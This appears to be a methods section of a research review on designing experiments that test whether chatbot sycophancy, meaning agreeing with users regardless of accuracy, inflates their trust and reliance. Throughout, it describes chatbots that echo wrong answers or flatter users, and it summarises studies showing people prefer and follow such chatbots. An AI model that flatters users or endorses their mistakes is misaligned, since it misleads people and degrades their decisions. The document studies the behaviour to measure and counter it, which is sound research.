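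## Experimental designs that can show whether agreement miscalibrates trust

A chatbot that agrees with wrong answers is less accurate than one that corrects them, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of agreement from the effect of accuracy. Researchers can instead build two chatbots that are equally accurate but agree with people at different rates, randomly assign people to one of them, and later give everyone the same kind of advice. If one group follows that advice more often, the difference must come from the agreement, because the chatbots have been equally accurate. It also means that at least one group is relying on its chatbot too much or too little.

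*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* used this logic to study agreement between an AI system's own sources of evidence. The system's advice was right 75% of the time whether its sources agreed or conflicted, so their agreement was unrelated to the advice's accuracy. Participants still followed the advice more when the sources agreed.

### Building two equally accurate chatbots

Suppose someone answers ten two-option questions alone and gets five right. The researchers then decide whether the chatbot will agree with each answer. The chatbot's advice is right when it agrees with a right answer or disagrees with a wrong one.

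| | Agreeable chatbot | Contrary chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with right answers | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Agrees with wrong answers | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Total agreements | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Right advice | 4 + 1 = 5 of 10 | 1 + 4 = 5 of 10 |

Researchers can make an adviser agree more often without changing its accuracy by having it agree with one more right answer for every extra wrong answer it agrees with. The first change adds a piece of right advice and the second removes one. Participants in Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment got about three answers in ten wrong, which allows at most three such pairs of changes per ten answers. The more agreeable advisers differed from the others by one pair. If participants got half their answers wrong, five pairs would be possible, enough to compare an adviser that always agrees with one that never does.

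An adviser that echoes the user is exactly as accurate as the user, so the fairest comparison is with an independent adviser of the same accuracy. If the user gets seven of ten questions right, the echoing adviser agrees ten times and is right seven times. An independent adviser that agrees with five of the user's right answers and one of the wrong ones, and corrects the other two wrong ones, is also right seven times but agrees only six times.

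Researchers can match advisers' accuracy exactly only if they know participants' first answers before they set the advice. Jones and colleagues had participants answer 30 questions, then selected the ones to discuss. Jaquiery and Yeung instead fixed in advance how likely each adviser was to agree with right and wrong answers. This worked when participants judged dots, because a computer kept participants' accuracy at about 71%. Both advisers were right 71% of the time, although one agreed with participants 77% of the time and the other 52%.

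When people dated historical events, only 59% of their first answers were right, and the more agreeable adviser was less accurate than the other (67% versus 71%). So accuracy can't explain why people without feedback preferred the agreeable adviser. People with feedback didn't prefer it, but its lower accuracy could have hidden a preference for agreement.

The researchers should choose at random which right and wrong answers the chatbot endorses. If it mostly endorsed answers people felt sure of, they might trust it for that reason. The quality of its arguments also matters, since the chatbot in Jones and colleagues' experiments sometimes struggled to defend a false answer coherently. The design helps with this problem because both chatbots argue for five right answers and five wrong ones.

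Equally accurate chatbots can differ in usefulness. The contrary chatbot corrects four of the five mistakes and the agreeable one corrects only one, so a person who can tell good arguments from bad ones will learn more from the contrary chatbot. In Jaquiery and Yeung's history experiments, participants' accuracy rose by 9 percentage points with the less agreeable adviser and by 4 with the more agreeable one, though a small difference in the advisers' accuracy contributed to that gap. If people come to trust a contrary chatbot more, it may be because they noticed that it helped them.

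### Giving everyone the same test trials

After the ten questions, every group goes through identical test trials in which the chatbot always disagrees with the person's first answer, because the usual reliance scores require disagreement. The chatbot is right and the person wrong on half of the trials, and the reverse is true on the other half. With eight trials, each person gets four pieces of right advice and four pieces of wrong advice, and the researchers can see how often people accept each kind. The test should use questions on which the groups were about equally confident at the start.

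Each test trial also changes the chatbot's record of agreement. After eight test trials in which both chatbots disagree with the user, the agreeable chatbot has agreed on 8 of 18 questions and the contrary one on 2 of 18, so the gap between them has shrunk from 60 percentage points to 33. Researchers can limit this by scattering the test trials among ordinary questions, on which each chatbot agrees at its usual rate.

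Jaquiery and Yeung did something similar when they compared an agreeable adviser with an accurate one. On 13.5% of questions, both advisers gave an estimate that was neither right nor close to the participant's. For example, if a participant dated the first four-minute mile to 1960, six years too late, the advice centred on 1948, six years too early. They included these questions to compare the advisers' influence when both gave the same kind of advice.

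People may also react to the surprise of a disagreement. Someone who thinks a chatbot flatters them might treat a rare objection as strong evidence that they are wrong, and so accept its test advice without trusting it in general. To check for this, researchers could add questions that the chatbot answers before the person does. If people in the agreeable group also rely more on those answers, surprise is not the whole explanation.

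Agreement can change people's confidence in themselves as well as their trust in the chatbot. If a chatbot contradicts someone eight times in ten, they may start to doubt their own ability and accept more advice, even if they don't trust the chatbot. If it agrees with them eight times in ten, they may trust it more but also feel surer of their own answers. These two effects could cancel out, so that agreement raises trust without raising reliance. Researchers can check for this by asking participants, after the learning phase, how many of ten similar questions the chatbot would get right and how many they would get right alone. In this example, the record supports an answer of five to both.

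### Interpreting the results

Suppose people who used the contrary chatbot accept 50% of the right test advice and 40% of the wrong advice, and rate their trust in the chatbot at 4.5 out of 7 on average. The table shows possible results for the agreeable group.

| Result in the agreeable group | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Final answers right | Trust rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
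| No difference | 50% | 40% | 55% | 4.5 |
| More acceptance of all advice | 65% | 55% | 55% | 5.2 |
| More acceptance of wrong advice only | 50% | 55% | 47.5% | 5.2 |
| Higher ratings only | 50% | 40% | 55% | 5.2 |
| More acceptance, same ratings | 65% | 55% | 55% | 4.5 |
| Less acceptance of all advice | 35% | 25% | 55% | 4.0 |

If people accept more of both the right and the wrong advice, agreement has made them more willing to rely on a chatbot that is no more accurate. This would not show up in decision accuracy, because the advice is right half the time and the extra right answers cancel out the extra wrong ones. But if only 30% of the chatbot's objections were right, the same change in acceptance would lower the share of right final answers from 57% to 51%.

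If people accepted more wrong advice but no more right advice, that would mean they had become worse at spotting errors, perhaps because they were reading the chatbot's arguments less critically. To show this, researchers must test whether acceptance rose more for wrong advice than for right advice. It is not enough to find a significant effect for wrong advice and a non-significant one for right advice, because the two estimates can still be similar, as they were for Yazan and colleagues' warm chatbot.

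If ratings rose but reliance didn't change, agreement would have improved people's opinion of the chatbot without changing how they used its advice. Naveed and Fain found a similar pattern, in which participants rated the accuracy-first chatbot as less respectful and less satisfying than the other versions but changed their opinions about as often with every version. In the email study, an AI model graded each draft from 0 to 5 without being told which chatbot the participant had used, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between chatbots.

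But those chatbots were not equally accurate when users pushed back, participants did not all receive the same test advice, and the groups were so small that the study could have missed moderate effects on behaviour. The conversations did affect more than ratings, since people who talked to the accuracy-first chatbot were more likely than those who talked to the default one to become less confident in their opinions.

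If reliance rises while ratings stay the same, people may not have noticed that they were relying on the chatbot more, or the questionnaire may have measured the wrong kind of trust. A fall in reliance would suggest that people were discounting the agreeable chatbot's answers or had become more confident in their own. That would also be miscalibration, since the contrary chatbot was no more accurate.

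Researchers could find out whether agreement raised reliance or contradiction lowered it by adding a third group that starts the test trials without having used the chatbot before. If this group accepts as much advice as the group that used the agreeable chatbot, then agreement only preserved the trust people started with, and contradiction reduced it.

### People who work alone and people who learn the answers

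People sometimes change an answer when they are asked again. On a two-option question, such a change looks the same as accepting the advice of a chatbot that disagreed. A control group that answers twice without a chatbot shows how often this happens. If 10% of answers change in the control group and 50% change in a chatbot group, the advice accounts for about 40 percentage points. The control group also shows whether people would have been better off without a chatbot, which a comparison between two chatbots cannot show.

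A no-chatbot group can help even when researchers didn't ask people for an answer before showing them the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) used such groups to estimate how often people accepted AI advice in earlier studies. Suppose 40% of people working alone choose an answer different from the AI's, and only 25% do so after seeing its advice. The advice has reduced disagreement by 15 of a possible 40 percentage points, an acceptance rate of 37.5%. When everyone working alone already agreed with the AI, the paper set the rate to zero, although people had no chance to show whether they would accept its advice. The method also needs a fixed recommendation for each question, so it can't measure reliance on a chatbot that repeats each user's own answer back to them.

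Giving participants feedback during the learning phase can help show why agreement affects reliance. People in both groups then see that their chatbot was right on five questions out of ten. If the difference in reliance disappears, people were probably using agreement as a substitute for information about accuracy. If it remains, they may value agreement for its own sake or remember the agreements better than the errors. Pescetelli and Yeung found that the more agreeable of two equally accurate advisers had more influence even when participants received feedback.

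### Varying tone separately

Researchers can vary tone separately from agreement by making four chatbots: agreeable and warm, agreeable and neutral, contrary and warm, and contrary and neutral. Comparing them shows whether warmth has an effect of its own and whether it changes the effect of agreement.

Yazan and colleagues kept the content of their replies constant by having the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral chatbot's answers. Participants rated the warm version 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78, so even the neutral chatbot seemed fairly warm. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* gave its sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots identical instructions on tone, formatting and style. But a reply that takes someone's side may still sound warmer to them, so researchers should have people rate the tone, as Yazan and colleagues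 did.

### Checking, paying and stakes

During the learning phase, researchers can give people access to a reliable source and record when they open it. The agreeable chatbot endorses four wrong answers, which people could correct by checking the source. If they check these answers less often than people without a chatbot do, agreement is discouraging checks that would have helped. Test trials would miss this harm because the chatbot never agrees with people during them.

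Charging people to consult a chatbot again makes their choice to do so more informative. Suppose a right answer pays 50 cents and a consultation costs 5 cents. Someone who cares only about money should pay only if they expect the chatbot to raise their chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points. If people pay more often for the agreeable chatbot than for an equally accurate contrary one, they may have too much faith in its advice, or they may be buying reassurance. Researchers could separate these explanations by offering some people the chatbot's reply only after they have submitted their final answer, when it can reassure them but can't improve their score.

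Conlon and Schwardmann used a milder incentive. After each conversation, participants said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a future task. They knew the researchers would carry out one of these choices for a randomly selected 1% of participants. Participants didn't have to pay for their choice, so it mainly measured which chatbot they preferred.

People may choose a chatbot for reasons that have little to do with the quality of its advice. In one of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose which one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic one received 54.6% of the choices. The people who picked it were more likely to say that it had understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while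 those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say that it had given the most objective advice.

Stakes affect both reliance and checking. Yazan and colleagues offered 10 pence a question, while many of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks offered a bonus of up to $3. These experiments differ too much for us to isolate the effect of stakes by comparing them. Researchers could measure that effect by randomly offering some people 10 cents for a right answer and others $3. If agreement raises reliance only when little is at stake, people may be accepting the chatbot's answers to save effort.

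### When to ask about trust

A trust questionnaire before the test trials could change the behaviour the researchers want to measure. Someone who has just rated a chatbot 6 out of 7 may follow its advice to be consistent, while someone else may guess the purpose of the study and start looking for errors. If the questionnaire comes afterwards, the test trials can affect the ratings. Jones and colleagues asked for ratings after a final conversation in which the adviser had always disagreed with the participant, and some people may have rated the adviser lower for that.

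The researchers can collect ratings from a random half of each group before the test trials and from the other half afterwards. Comparing the halves shows whether giving ratings changed people's reliance and whether the test trials changed their ratings. Pescetelli and Yeung collected ratings before their experiments began and again after every second block of questions. They subtracted the initial ratings to remove first impressions of the advisers' appearance. Because every participant gave ratings repeatedly, the design can't show whether doing so affected later decisions.

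Participants' answers to different questions may not be independent. In the experiment that varied agreement and accuracy separately, Pescetelli and Yeung asked about accuracy, likeability, trustworthiness and influence. They suggest that participants may have based all their ratings on agreement, the most obvious difference between the advisers.

Researchers can also ask for trust ratings before and after people learn the right answers. If the agreeable chatbot is rated 0.7 points higher at first but only 0.1 points higher once everyone knows that both chatbots were right on half the questions, most of the original difference probably came from mistaken beliefs about accuracy. If the difference stays at 0.7, liking is a more plausible explanation. The answers should come after the test trials so that they can't affect reliance, and some people should give only the later rating, because those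 who rate twice may stick to their first rating.

### How many people an experiment needs

If each person has only one test trial, the result is a single yes or no, and the groups must be large. Suppose agreement raises acceptance from 50% to 60%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 385

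A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so about 390 is a sensible target. In their first experiment, Jones and colleagues had between 37 and 44 people in each group, and each person had one final trial. An experiment with about 40 people per group can reliably detect a difference between 50% and 80%, but would usually miss one between 50% and 60%. Their groups were big enough to detect the large effect of repeated errors, but agreement may have a smaller effect.

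Giving each person more test trials reduces the number of people needed, but eight answers from one person provide less information than single answers from eight people, because some people accept more advice than others. If two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, giving each person eight trials instead of one reduces the number of people needed per group from about 390 to about 120. Analyzing only the four trials with wrong advice raises that number to about 160.

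### Why mediation analysis can't settle the cause

Even a large experiment may not show that agreement increases reliance by raising trust. Researchers often use mediation analysis to test this explanation, but they have usually assigned participants to chatbots at random and only measured their trust, without manipulating it.

Suppose the agreeable chatbot's arguments impress 60% of people and the contrary chatbot's impress 40%. Everyone who is impressed gives a high trust rating and follows the advice, and the others do neither. In a mediation analysis, trust would appear to account for the whole effect of agreement on reliance. But if being impressed caused both the rating and the behaviour, raising trust in some other way would not make anyone follow the advice.

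Percentages in mediation results are also easy to misread. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a three-week study that measured how inclined people were to seek advice from AI and from those close to them. The paper attributes 59% of the sycophantic chatbot's effect to feeling understood, 48% to finding the conversations helpful and 34% to feeling good afterwards. These add up to 141%, so they can't be separate shares of the effect. The three feelings probably overlap, and the study did not vary any of them independently.

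A better test changes trust without changing how much the chatbot agrees, for example by telling a random half of the people in each group that experts had checked the chatbot's advice. If this raises reported trust but not reliance, trust is unlikely to explain much of agreement's effect on reliance. If reliance rises too, trust becomes a more plausible cause, although the message could also affect reliance directly.

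### What a single session misses

People may need weeks to develop a habit of asking a chatbot or to stop checking its answers. In the three-week study, 1,364 people were assigned to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal topics with it every other day. Over the three weeks, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic and neutral chatbots, which a single session could not have shown. The feeling grew faster with the sycophantic chatbot, although neither chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

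People who used the sycophantic chatbot also reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), but they did not spend detectably less time with others. Throughout the study, they reported stronger intentions to follow the chatbot's advice.

Because the researchers set the schedule, the number of conversations doesn't show whether people formed a habit. A later experiment could leave the chatbot available after the required sessions and record who returns. It could also repeat the test trials each week and log how often people check answers throughout the study, to see whether those with an agreeable chatbot check less over time.

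### Personal advice without an answer key

Dilemmas such as whether to confront a friend have no verifiable right answer, but outside judges can provide a substitute, as the Reddit voters did for Cheng and colleagues. Researchers could have a panel judge a set of dilemmas and keep those on which most members agree. They could then choose ten for each participant, five on which the participant's first view matches the panel's and five on which it doesn't. The calculation is the same as before, with the panel's view in place of the right answer.

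Such an experiment would show whether agreement moves people away from the panel's view. That is not always a mistake, because judges share the assumptions of their time and culture and may have heard only one side of a quarrel. They should hear from both parties where possible and should not know which chatbot the person used. Keeping only the dilemmas on which judges agree also excludes the hardest ones, where people may most want advice.

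Agreeing with a decision differs from agreeing with the reasons behind it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* separated the two by asking 121 people about their values and building three advisers for each person. In one dilemma, someone who cares most about family is deciding whether to accept a promotion. One adviser recommends declining because being present for the children matters. Another also recommends declining, but because it leaves the person free for a bigger offer later. The third recommends accepting because the money will support the family.

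Across eight dilemmas, people most often chose to ask the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision (40% of choices). This preference weakened when they imagined using the advisers for new tasks. The share who wanted none of the advisers rose from 12% for a consultation to 38% for letting an adviser act on their behalf.

These choices were hypothetical, and no adviser was known to be right, so the study can't show whether anyone's trust was excessive. It does show that an experiment on "agreement" should specify what the chatbot agrees with. Researchers also learn more by asking whether people would consult an adviser, let it draft a message or let it act than by asking only whether they trust it.

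If participants discussed a real conflict, researchers could ask them a month later what they did and how the relationship is now. With permission, they could also ask the other person how they see it. Researchers should contact everyone, including participants who did not use a chatbot, because many quarrels resolve on their own.

Later regret is worth measuring, but researchers should compare it among everyone assigned to each chatbot, not only those who acted. Suppose 60 of 100 people with an agreeable chatbot send an angry message and 30 regret it, while 20 of 100 with a neutral chatbot send one and 12 regret it. Regret is lower with the agreeable chatbot among senders (50% against 60%), but much higher among everyone assigned (30% against 12%). Comparing only senders is misleading because the chatbot influenced who sent a message. Researchers should also ask people who didn't send one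 whether they regret staying silent.

Regret depends partly on luck, since a reckless message may get a kind reply. It also misses people who still believe the chatbot's account of the quarrel. A chatbot that keeps reassuring people after the decision could lower their regret without having given good advice. Researchers therefore need the outside judgements and the follow-up as well.

### The MIT project

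LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes a project at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that covers some of these points. Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo, who work with Sinan Aral, distinguish numerical sycophancy, which moves an answer away from the facts and towards the user's belief, from verbal sycophancy, which is flattery, reassurance and a pleasing tone. The researchers are first measuring both in leading models, then testing how far different levels shift people's opinions, and finally studying the quality of people's decisions. They have not yet reported results.

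The team plans to randomise both the chatbot's replies and how people interact with it, which could show whether some ways of using a chatbot protect people from its sycophancy. They also ask about people's starting confidence and whether they recognise the sycophancy. Differences linked to confidence or recognition will be harder to interpret, because confident people, for example, may also differ in knowledge or experience.

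An experiment can meet the equal-accuracy criterion by varying verbal sycophancy while keeping the answers the same. If people give more weight to the same number when it comes with flattery, the flattery is responsible. Varying numerical sycophancy also changes accuracy, because moving an answer towards a mistaken user's estimate makes it less accurate. Comparing high and low levels of numerical sycophancy can therefore show whether it harms decisions, but not whether agreement increases trust when the advice is equally accurate.

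Researchers could fix this by matching the size of the errors. Suppose a tax bill is really $4,000 and the user guesses $5,000. A sycophantic chatbot says $4,600, and a comparison chatbot says $3,400. Both are wrong by $600, but the sycophantic answer is $400 from the user's guess and the other is $1,600 away. As with the yes-or-no questions, the less agreeable advice is more useful. A user who averages their guess with the advice ends up at $4,800 with the sycophantic chatbot and $4,200 with the other, because the user's error and the comparison chatbot's error are in opposite directions and partly cancel out.

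### Which measure answers which question

| Research question | Measure needed | Measures that can't answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Do people like an agreeable chatbot more? | Ratings of enjoyment or warmth | Reliance, decision accuracy |
| Do they say they trust it more? | Separate ratings of competence and integrity | Thumbs-up, choosing to chat again |
| Does agreement make people follow later advice more? | Acceptance of identical test advice from equally accurate chatbots | Trust ratings, matching answers while the chatbot agrees |
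| Do people expect more accuracy than the chatbot delivers? | Predicted accuracy compared with actual accuracy | A trust rating alone |
| Does agreement make people worse at spotting errors? | Change in acceptance of wrong advice compared with the change for right advice | Acceptance of wrong advice alone |
| Does agreement discourage checking? | Logged checks of the same answers with and without a chatbot | Trust ratings, acceptance on test trials |
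| Does the chatbot leave people worse off? | Decision accuracy compared with a no-chatbot group | Satisfaction, a comparison of two chatbots |
| Does greater trust cause greater reliance? | An experiment that also changes trust by another route | Mediation analysis alone |
| Do people form a habit of relying on it? | Voluntary use and checking over weeks or months | Intention to return after one session |
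| Does it improve personal decisions? | Outside judges who don't know the group, follow-up and regret among everyone assigned | Feeling in the right, satisfaction straight after the chat |
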